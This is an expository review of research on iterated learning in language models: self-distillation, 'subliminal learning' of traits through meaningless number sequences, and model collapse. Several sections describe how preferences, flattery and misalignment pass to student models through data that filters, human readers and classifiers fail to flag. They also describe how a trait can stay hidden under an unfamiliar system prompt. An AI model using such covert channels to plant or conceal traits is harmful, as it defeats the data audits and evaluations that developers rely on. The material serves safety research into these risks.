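In the ridge theory, the strongest patterns survive, and a pattern's strength depends on the learner as well as on the inputs. Mobahi and colleagues point to earlier results showing that very wide neural networks behave approximately like a regression with a fixed rule for how similar any two inputs are. The architecture determines that rule. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters across a picture, so it can easily learn to recognise a shape wherever it appears. A network without this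 design may have to learn the shape separately in each position.

In the unfiltered alien-language chains, people stopped distinguishing colours. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, though, and a network could keep that distinction. If colour had a strength of 10 for the network and shape a strength of 1, five rounds with a penalty of 1 would leave 62% of the colour pattern and 3% of the shape pattern. The network's categories would still become simpler, as people's did.

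Furlanello and colleagues' experiments show that both the teacher and the student affect what the student learns. A DenseNet trained by a small network of another type had an error rate of 25%, compared with its teacher's 30%. It avoided some of its teacher's mistakes, perhaps because they were hard for its architecture to reproduce. But the same DenseNet had an error rate of 18% when it learned from the original labels, so it had also inherited many mistakes that it could have avoided.

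Repeated distillation therefore favours whatever the student's architecture fits easily, which may not be what people find simple. Language models are more likely to keep human distinctions than networks that start from random weights, because pretraining on human text probably makes many of those distinctions easy to fit. The distinctions most likely to be lost are those that people consider important but that rarely affect which word comes next.

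## How traits pass down a chain of distilled language models

A student model can miss details in its training data and also acquire traits that are never mentioned in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can pick up another model's preference for owls from output containing only numbers. They call this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

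### A preference hidden in numbers

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it to love owls. They then asked this teacher to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed answers that didn't fit a strict number format, which were 23 to 38% of the total according to Vo and colleagues. Each student was a copy of GPT-4.1 without the system prompt, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

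Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that after this training, students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. For students whose teacher had no favourite, the figure was 12%. This control was necessary because training on any list of numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

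The effect also appeared when teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to math problems. Teachers could pass on misalignment, here a broad tendency to give harmful answers, through numbers, even after the team removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues looked for hints of the trait that the filter might have missed. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put the data into a model's prompt as examples. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The same numbers have little effect unless a model trains on them, so a prompt chain would probably lose the preference at once.

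The effect also depended on the student's base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not students built on Qwen2.5. Traits could pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step to imitate the teacher can't take the student further from the teacher and will usually bring it closer. This holds for any training data.

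In outline, let δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves the student by ηJᵀJδ to reduce that difference, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

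δ·(ηJᵀJδ) = η·|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves the opposite way. The student gains nothing only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs the student is copying. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the result would no longer be a square.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its tendency to write high numbers is 2a + b, and its liking for owls is a + 3b. Training one copy to like owls moves the weights in the proportion 1 to 3, say to a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. This raises its liking for owls to 1 and also raises its tendency to write high numbers to 0.5. A second copy is trained only to match that tendency of 0.5. Its weights move in the proportion 2 to 1, to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which gives it a liking for owls of 0.5. In a different base model, the liking for owls might be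 a − 3b, and the same training on numbers would lower it to −0.1.

The theorem covers only a single step near the starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about a full training run, in which the weights may change a lot. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from a small image classifier that the student can keep moving in the teacher's direction over many steps.

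The classifier experiment is a useful check because it involves no language. The teacher network has ten outputs for handwritten digits and some spare outputs that nobody trains. Learning the digits changes the spare outputs anyway, because all the outputs share the earlier layers. The student then learns to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on pictures of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, but afterwards it recognises digits much better than chance.

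Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that the number of spare outputs limits how much passes to the student. This transmission bottleneck does not depend on whether the material makes sense. Random noise even works better than real pictures, which they attribute to noise activating more of the network.

### Ten generations of number sequences

Cloud and colleagues tested one step from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues repeated the step ten times in each of three chains, starting every generation from a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the first teacher on 90 examples, pairing each of 15 questions with six answers that named owls. This teacher then generated 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept those made up only of digits, spaces and punctuation. The next model was trained on these numbers and generated new ones for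 its successor, so only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

The team measured the trait in two ways. They asked each model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should discuss, and counted how many of its 60 answers mentioned owls. They also measured how far the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a question, had moved from the base model's. They measured this movement along the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers' activations. To keep the test fair, they calculated the direction for each chain from the teachers of the other two chains.

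| | First teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Internal measure, as a share of the teacher's | 1 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The untrained base model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The internal figures are for layer 24 of 28. Layer 16 gave almost the same result at generation ten, but an earlier layer kept only 0.47.

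The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Losses then became smaller, with the internal measure retaining 95.5% of its value per generation from generations one to five and 98.5% from five to ten. In Griffiths and Kalish's theory, by contrast, the influence of a chain's starting point eventually shrinks by a constant fraction per generation.

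The internal measure closely follows a curve proportional to k^(−0.11), where k is the generation. Fitted to the first seven generations alone, the curve predicted the last three to within 0.002. On this curve, each doubling of the chain's length lowers the measure by only about 7%, and a model at generation 100 would still have 0.45 of the teacher's value. But ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a lower level.

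These percentages probably overstate how well a typical chain would do. The team chose two of the three first teachers because most of their output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer when asked about animals.

The worst teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers, which left only 444 usable sequences, and its student did not acquire the trait. To test whether the student had too little data, the team trained students on 444 sequences from one of the successful teachers. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's roughly 19,700 sequences. Both figures come from an older set of questions, on which the base model mentioned owls in 2.5% of answers. A narrow enough bottleneck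 can therefore stop the trait from passing on, even though filtering the content can't.

The experiment also tested only one harmless preference in one model. Nature Asia notes a similar limit in the original study, where the models' favourite animals and trees are simple traits compared with most that would worry a developer.

### A trait that is present but not expressed

Qwen2.5's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Vo and colleagues used this prompt throughout training. When they removed it for testing, the first teachers still mentioned owls in 80% of their answers, but the generation-ten students mentioned them in none of 180. With a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT, these students mentioned owls three times in 180 answers.

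The internal measure fell too. Without any system prompt, it was about 27% of the teachers' value and positive for every question. It was almost exactly zero in two comparison chains, one with no owl training and one whose first teacher had failed to pass on the trait.

A positive reading doesn't prove that the trace is specifically about owls. The students also scored positive on a direction built from two sets of questions about dolphins, which should have had nothing to do with owls.

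Better evidence comes from steering, which means adding a fixed set of values to a model's activations as it writes. The researchers took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the base model, and added it to the base model's activations. With no system prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, although the students never did under that condition. The same procedure with models from the two comparison chains had no such effect. So the change that training made to the students still contained the trait. Because the researchers measured that change with the default prompt, the test doesn't show how much of the trait is active without it.

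*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason for the silence, which is that a student shows the trait mainly under the prompt it was trained with. In one experiment, a student trained under Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it. The base model's rate was 9%. Another student, trained under a prompt that named ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of answers with that prompt and about 1% with Qwen's.

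They then switched the student's training on and off at individual words. When the trait was a preference for cats or eagles, training only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the effect. The students had apparently tied the preference to the words that accompanied every training example. A developer who tests such a model under a different system prompt could easily conclude that the trait is gone. It is still unknown whether a student that never expresses the trait could pass it on.

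### Repeated rounds when the trait is visible

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied chains in which the training text openly displayed the trait. The seven traits included flattery, misalignment, cynicism about people, superstitious optimism and a mystical style of writing. Most chains restarted from the original model in each round, as those of Vo and colleagues did. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the team counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later as amplification.

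The traits usually faded or stayed the same. When models wrote free-form documents for their successors, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. The exceptions depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. As in other chains, models copied more faithfully when they learned from more examples. When each model learned from 250 or 1,000, the mystical style stayed roughly level, and in some longer chains it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

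When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually got worse. One such model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, which a developer would easily notice.

Amplification was much more reliable in a different kind of training, in which each new model learned to prefer the previous model's answers to those of the original model. Superstitious optimism and the mystical style often kept growing, sometimes to an extreme, when the weights carried over between rounds, but mostly did not when every round restarted from the original weights. Each round pushes the model further from the original, and a restart removes the accumulated change. Continually updating one model on its own preferred answers is therefore riskier than the chains with restarts would suggest.

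### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Most of these studies trained only a small part of the model, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the change. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights contains 16 million numbers, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000 to train.

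Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded it was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found it only with low-rank training, in three families of models, but interpreted this differently. They argue that a system prompt about owls works much like adding one fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Training all the weights also passed on such directions, but less strongly and less consistently.

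Later results favour the second interpretation, with a correction. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared and the effect weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

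But low rank isn't essential. High-rank adapters that barely acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences acquired it strongly when the team penalised large changes to the weights. More sequences also helped, but repeating the same ones did not have the same effect. Full training worked too, but needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt also obtained the effect without low-rank training when they steered the teacher instead of prompting it.

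Feng and colleagues suggest that the restrictions work by favouring simple solutions. A student could imitate its teacher's numbers by learning thousands of small, unrelated habits. If it shares the teacher's base model, it could produce many of the same habits just by coming to prefer cats. A restricted student has to learn the simpler solution. The patterns that are easiest to fit also survive best in Mobahi and colleagues' theory of self-distillation.

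The ten-generation chains used adapters of rank 16, so they would probably have lost the trait much sooner if every student had trained all its weights on the same amount of data. Commercial developers can take only limited reassurance from this, because their training sets are far larger.

### Traits that cross between model families

The number experiments suggest that a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a student from another family. This may not work for ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Instead of writing new data, the teacher scored each pair by

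w = [log P(r⁺|p,s) − log P(r⁻|p,s)] − [log P(r⁺|p) − log P(r⁻|p)],

where p is the question and s is a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. A high score means that the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them. The collection contained no Spanish, but the student began to answer in Spanish. Preferences for animals and a malicious persona passed in the same way, including to students from other model families.

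The proposed explanation is that many weak connections add up. Suppose each pair shifts a model by 0.01, either towards Spanish or away from it. In a random set of 10,000 pairs, most of these shifts cancel, leaving a total of about 1 either way. If all 10,000 selected pairs shift the model towards Spanish, the total is 100, although no single pair looks unusual.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that data selected this way can carry flattery and misalignment to different student models. But in these experiments someone deliberately searched the data for a trait, which is different from a teacher model passing one on by accident.

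There is also evidence that a teacher's own answers can carry a preference to a student from another model family. Feng and colleagues review experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests, and a filter removed anything that seemed to reveal the preference. Students with a different base model still picked it up. Later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often spot. Some of what passes between families may therefore be ordinary meaning too faint for a filter to catch. Vo and colleagues mention another possibility, proposed by Aden-Ali's team, that different models may represent ordinary language similarly but number sequences differently.

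### Transmission without meaning

Learners in human chains can use only the examples they see and what they already expect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the colour categories survived even though the words for them kept changing. In the chains with alien languages, details disappeared if people couldn't work them out from a few examples.

Subliminal learning has almost the opposite pattern. An owl preference can pass between models through thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but rearranging the numbers stops the transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers have some faint meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of a base model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should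 weaken any meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections inside the network carry much of the signal, though it doesn't rule out some contribution from meaning.

Bayes' rule helps to explain how a model can learn from meaningless data. Data are evidence for a hypothesis if they are more probable under it than under the alternatives. Suppose an owl-loving copy of a model is, on average, 1% more likely than an unchanged copy to write each sequence in the training set. Then 444 sequences multiply the odds that the owl-loving copy wrote them by about 80, and 10,000 sequences multiply the odds by about 10⁴³. A Bayesian student that began with odds of 1 to 1,000 would still find this unlikely after 444 sequences, but would be practically certain of it after 10,000.

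Drawing this conclusion requires information about exactly how a preference for owls changes the model's numbers, which people and unrelated models don't have. A student with the same starting weights doesn't calculate these odds either, but training changes it as though it had that information, because its own numbers and preferences are connected in the same accidental way.

Such a code can carry arbitrary content. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random directions, the students learned those directions too, although their behaviour didn't change meaningfully. *Subliminal Steering* reports that steered teachers can make students favour specific multi-word phrases.

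A student can acquire only some traits, though. MIT lecture notes describe these effects as drawing out tendencies that a model already has instead of adding new information. An experiment by Blank and colleagues fits this view. Of the 16 animals they tried, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) failed to pass from teacher to student, and steering the base model directly had no effect for those four either. Transmission may not depend on what the data means, but the student still has to be able to represent the trait.

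The theory of iterated learning allows for slow decay of this kind. If a chain drifts towards what its learners expect, owl preferences should fade, because the base model almost never mentions owls. With thousands of examples per generation, the drift can be very slow. Unlike in human chains, material that people would find impossible to learn isn't necessarily hard for a related model. A bottleneck removes such material only by limiting the amount of data, so a wide enough one lets it through whether or not it is simple, useful or recognisable to people.

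Concepts could pass down in the same way. If a teacher places the border between two categories somewhere odd, students built on the same base model might inherit that border from text that never mentions either category. None of these experiments tested this with a whole category system. When Qwen3 produced examples for its own further training, teacher and student shared their weights, so traits could have passed this way. Changing to an unrelated base model, as happened between Qwen2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, should block most traits that depend on shared weights, but may not block those that ordinary language can carry.

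## Language models trained repeatedly on their own text

Model collapse is the loss of diversity or accuracy from repeated training on model outputs. It can happen without language or a neural network. For example, repeatedly refitting a bell curve to samples drawn from the previous fit makes the curve lose its width.

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first model fits a curve to 100 of these values. Each later model fits a curve to 100 values drawn from the curve before it. All of them use maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the observed values most probable. The fitted variance is then

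s² = (1/100)·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the 100 values. Values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so s² is on average only 99% of that curve's variance. The expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, to 0.90 after ten generations and about 0.37 after 100.

A typical chain loses even more variance than the average suggests, because a few chains with large variances raise the average. By generation 100, half of all chains have a variance below about 0.13. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would correct the 1% error and keep the expected variance at 1, but the variance of a typical chain would still fall to about 0.36 after 100 generations. This happens because random ups and downs don't cancel out. For example, a loss of 10% followed by a gain of 10% leaves 99%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse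 in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance falls to zero with either formula. The number of generations needed for a given loss of variance grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so with a million values per generation it would take about 10,000 times as long.

### What fresh data change

Including real values in every round stops the collapse. The table gives results for the bell curve after 100 generations. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the fitted mean and the true mean of 0.

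| Data for each new fit | Expected variance | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values from the last curve | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 99 from the last curve, 1 real | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 90 from the last curve, 10 real | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| All earlier data, plus 100 values from the last curve | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 100 real values | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In every row, the expected variance and the square of the typical error add up to 1, apart from rounding. On average, the variance that the curve loses equals the squared error in its mean.

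Ten real values in each batch of 100 are enough to keep the variance near its true value. Keeping all earlier data works even better, although the original real values make up only 1% of the collection by generation 100. Each new batch is a smaller share of the data, so it moves the mean less than the previous one. The squared errors add up to at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/100, or about 0.016.

Generating more data each time can also limit the error, but only if the amount grows fast enough. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, studied chains that discard the old data. If only the mean is unknown, the expected squared error of its estimate is the sum 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …, where the n's are the sizes of successive batches. With batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on, this sum grows without bound. If each batch is twice as large as the last, the expected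 squared error never exceeds twice that of the first fit.

### The 2024 warning

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events (the tails of the distribution), from late collapse, in which it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original. They traced both to three kinds of error: samples are finite, models may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training procedures are imperfect. Only the first affects the bell curve. In repeated self-distillation, by contrast, students see their teacher's exact predictions and lose weak patterns because of how they learn.

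Finite samples remove rare items first, because an item that fails to appear in one generation can't return in the next. Suppose each model only copies the word frequencies in its training data, and a word occurs λ times in the original text. From the formulas of Suresh and colleagues, the probability that the word survives k rounds is approximately

1 − exp(−λ·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

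After ten rounds, g is about 0.17. A word that occurred once has a 16% chance of surviving, one that occurred ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive. Chance alone removes the rare words here, as it does when speakers copy each other's words at random.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m, which they trained further on Wikipedia text. They gave it each block of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on what it wrote. They measured performance by perplexity, where a score of 34 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real text had lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it again. In one example, the fifth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church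 towers by writing about something translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was minor when the team included a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

In this experiment, the models wrote by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so they favoured common text before any learning took place. But the prompts came from the original Wikipedia text in every generation, so even the chain with "no original data" was still prompted with human writing.

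### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't usually throw away their old data. In their experiments, they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. According to Suresh and colleagues, this avoided collapse in several kinds of generative model. Gerstgrasser's team also proved that accumulating data this way limits errors in linear regression, and Dey and Donoho extended that result to a much wider class of models.

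Whether this settles the matter depends on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, in three families:

- The error on real data increases. Some researchers count any increase, others only a catastrophic one, and others only growth without limit.
- The distribution changes shape. Its variance may shrink towards zero, whole groups of items may vanish or merge, rare items may disappear, or the model may produce things that never occur in real data.
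- Additional training data become less useful than they would be without generated data.

These differences have led researchers to disagree about the same graph. In one experiment, the error of a model that generates pictures of faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they applied the term to any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues applied it only to unlimited growth, so they took the result as evidence that adding data prevents collapse.

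Whether the bell curve example counts as collapse can depend on the definition. If each fit divides by 100 to estimate the variance, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds 1, because the variance shrinks and the mean moves less each generation. If it divides by 99, the expected variance stays at 1 and the expected squared error grows by 0.01 per generation without limit. Only the second version meets the definition that requires unlimited error, but in both versions almost every chain ends as a narrow spike.

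Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that most predictions of catastrophe depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after each generation. But they consider the loss of rare data, which is one definition of model collapse, a real threat. That definition matters most for concepts, because a model can lose an uncommon category with hardly any effect on its average error. An archive of human text protects the uncommon categories it contains, but it can't supply words for things that people begin to talk about later.

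### One point from outside

A single outside data point per generation can be enough to prevent collapse, according to a 2026 paper in *Physical Review Letters*. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), an earlier version of that paper, gives the mathematics for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes bell curves, coin flips and many models of interacting particles.

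When these models learn by maximum likelihood only from their own samples, the averages that determine their parameters have no tendency to rise or fall. They change randomly until they reach a value where they stay fixed. A model of a coin, for example, ends up producing only heads or only tails.

Now suppose that every generation also sees m points from an outside source q, and that learners may have a prior p₀. If each generation is large, the long-run probability of a model with parameters θ is proportional to

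p₀(θ)²·exp(−2m·D(q‖θ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outside source and the model. Without a prior, the first factor drops out. The chain collapses if the expression can't be turned into a proper probability distribution, as happens when there is neither a prior nor any outside data.

For a fair coin, this formula shows that one real flip per generation keeps the model from getting stuck at all heads or all tails. But over a very long run, its estimated probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chain doesn't preserve the fact that the coin is fair. With ten real flips per generation, the typical error falls to about 0.11. The single real value in the bell-curve table, like the single real flip, stopped the collapse but left a large error in the mean.

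The factor p₀(θ)² connects this result to iterated learning. The learners here are maximisers, because they choose the most probable parameters. A chain of samplers reproduces its prior, but this chain reproduces the square of its prior. If the prior makes one parameter value twice as probable as another, the chain spends about four times as long near it. Jangjoo and colleagues add that maximum likelihood amplifies accidents in the starting data, while priors and other restrictions bring out the learner's built-in biases.

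A prior doesn't always help. In a model of counts, such as calls received in an hour, the chain still fell to zero with a prior that favours small numbers, though a small amount of outside data prevented this. King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", while the 2025 version of the paper says only that it may. The press release also reports a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. Borkar's *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2025) likewise found that any samples from an outside source, however few, change the long-run behaviour.

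None of this work shows that one human sentence would protect a large language model. Marsili thinks the mathematics could also describe processes outside AI, and in Foffano's *Lost in Retraining* he mentions word of mouth and cultural transmission between generations.

### Collapse as cultural evolution

These statistical accounts explain why rare things disappear, but they do little to explain which grammatical forms go first or whether anything orderly replaces them. Some linguists focus mainly on the loss. In *Losing our Tail*, an opinion piece that concentrates on translation technology, Vanmassenhove (2025) warns that collapse could remove linguistic forms, grammatical features and cultural nuance from many languages.

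*Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (2024), a one-page letter to *Nature*, offered another interpretation by comparing self-training with the way people pass on language. Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths wrote the letter, although some papers credit it to Shumailov. It also has the title *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. The letter argues that human languages have to be both easy to learn and expressive enough to use. Self-training keeps the pressure to be easy to learn but, like the unfiltered alien-language chains, doesn't require anyone to understand the result.

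Guo and colleagues tested this idea on two 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They began with 50,000 passages of human text. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original base model on those continuations. They ran every condition five times.

They also compared three ways of selecting the text that trained the next generation. One kept everything, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that scored best on three tasks. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, checked whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. These are the results for LLaMA-2:

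| | Human text | Start | Generation 3, unfiltered | Generation 10, unfiltered | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of English verbs | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Compositionality | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Success with new sentences | – | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Different words in use | 31,204 | 28,412 | 23,247 | 14,209 | – | 22,847 |

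Regularity is the share of regular forms in a set of 200 verbs. Compositionality is a version of topographic similarity. It measures whether sentences that describe similar relations, such as someone giving something to someone, also have similar grammatical structures. In the test with new sentences, a model sees five examples and then translates the new sentences into logical formulas.

### Verbs that became regular

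The verbs changed much as they do in human languages. By the third generation, models were writing *wringed* instead of *wrung*, while the far more common *went* mostly lasted until the tenth. About 94% of the new regular forms appeared where a past tense belonged, as in "She wringed the cloth and hung it on the line," so they were not random errors. The regularity score for German verbs also rose, from 0.48 to 0.70. In Turkish, where vowels in endings have to match those in the stem, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.91.

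The sampling method can't easily explain this. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which makes the more probable options even more probable. If a model gives *wrung* a 90% probability and *wringed* 10%, it will write them in a ratio of about 94 to 6. They also used nucleus sampling, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. If the next model learned the 94 to 6 ratio exactly, it would never write *wringed*. This sharpening should protect an established irregular form, so the spread of *wringed* suggests that the models were extending a rule.

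The result is still surprising because every generation started from a base model that had already learned the irregular forms. Each generation's training text must have outweighed that earlier learning. A replication by another team would be valuable, especially with larger and more recent models than these two from 2023.

The team compared the models with people by plotting change against frequency. Change fell linearly with the logarithm of frequency in both, with a slope of −8.0 for the models and −7.2 in human data that Morgan and Levy published in 2016. The slopes are close, but the human study used different material. Similar slopes are also fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many processes affect rare items more than common ones. A proper test would require people and models to learn the same forms from the same examples.

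### Constructions that disappeared

The team also tracked 50 grammatical constructions and measured their diversity by entropy. After ten unfiltered generations, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of their original entropy and the most common quarter kept 88%. They counted a construction as surviving while it kept at least half of its original entropy:

- Simple transitive sentences and other core structures lasted 8.7 generations on average.
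- Passives and comparatives lasted 6.1.
- Clefts, such as "It was Mary who called", and similar ways of managing emphasis lasted 4.2.
- Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on the wider conversation lasted 3.1.

Guo and colleagues argue that models handle grammatical form better than a speaker's purpose, so they first lose the constructions that depend on purpose. They say that ordinary model collapse would predict uniform loss. But in the early collapse that Shumailov's team described, rare things disappear first, and clefts and rhetorical questions are rarer than simple sentences. Across the 50 constructions, survival had a correlation of 0.73 with the logarithm of frequency, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation in survival. Showing that purpose also matters would require comparing equally common constructions.

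The sampling method is a plausible cause of this loss of variation. Temperature and nucleus sampling both remove unlikely choices every time a model writes, even if the model has learned them perfectly. The final text had 3.52 bits of construction diversity at a temperature of 1.0, 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. In experiments by Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, people also removed variation mainly when they responded.

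The number of different words fell by half. The team also reports that the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest, fell from 1.07 to 0.82. A lower exponent by itself means words are used more evenly, although the team interprets it as narrowing. The smaller vocabulary is clearer evidence of loss.

### A rise and then a fall

The study's most distinctive result concerns compositionality. In the unfiltered chains, it rose for three generations and then fell well below the level of human text, whereas a steady loss of information would have made it fall from the start. Mistral's score likewise rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and then fell to 0.34. Success with new sentences also rose and then fell.

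The team's explanation is that learning first removes irregular structure, so similar meanings more often have similar forms. Since nothing rewards a text for being understood, the chain keeps simplifying until it loses distinctions the structure depended on. Other measures fit this account. The effective number of independent dimensions of meaning hardly changed during the rise, from 12.4 to 12.1, but had fallen to 7.2 by generation ten.

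The early rise might come from the removal of noise in human text. To test this, the researchers started other chains from artificial text with no irregular forms. Compositionality began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and ended at 0.33. They consider this strong evidence against the noise explanation, but the rise is much less well established than the fall, because it was only 0.02 and the final values of individual runs ranged from 0.29 to 0.33.

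Training that began with human text ended at 0.31, and training that began with artificial text ended at 0.33. Griffiths and Kalish's theory would predict such similar endpoints if all generations share a prior. Narrower bottlenecks sped up the process. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, compositionality peaked in the first or second generation. Lower temperatures had a similar effect.

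### What the task-based filter adds

Random filtering hardly changed anything, so the benefit of the task-based filter can't come from having less text. The task-based filter kept compositionality above its starting value, limited the growth in verb regularity and saved more than half of the words that the unfiltered chain lost, though a fifth of the original vocabulary still disappeared. With the filter at a temperature of 0.5, compositionality stayed only at 0.39, slightly below its starting value.

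Guo and colleagues treat the filter as communicative pressure. The comparison has some merit, because a passage would score badly if no reader could answer questions about it. But the model writes a continuation without an intended message, and the evaluator can't ask for clarification or reward the model for trying another wording.

Another explanation is that the filter brings in outside information. LLaMA-2-13B learned from human text, so its scores add some knowledge of human language to every generation, much as a few real data points do in the bell-curve chain. Filtering with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, gave similar results and kept compositionality at 0.47. Flan-T5-XL's scores were almost unrelated to how closely a passage resembled its own output, so it is unlikely that the filter simply selected text like its own. But Flan-T5-XL also learned from human text, so it could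 bring in outside information too. Testing a filter that selected fluent, human-sounding text regardless of how informative it was would help to separate the two explanations.

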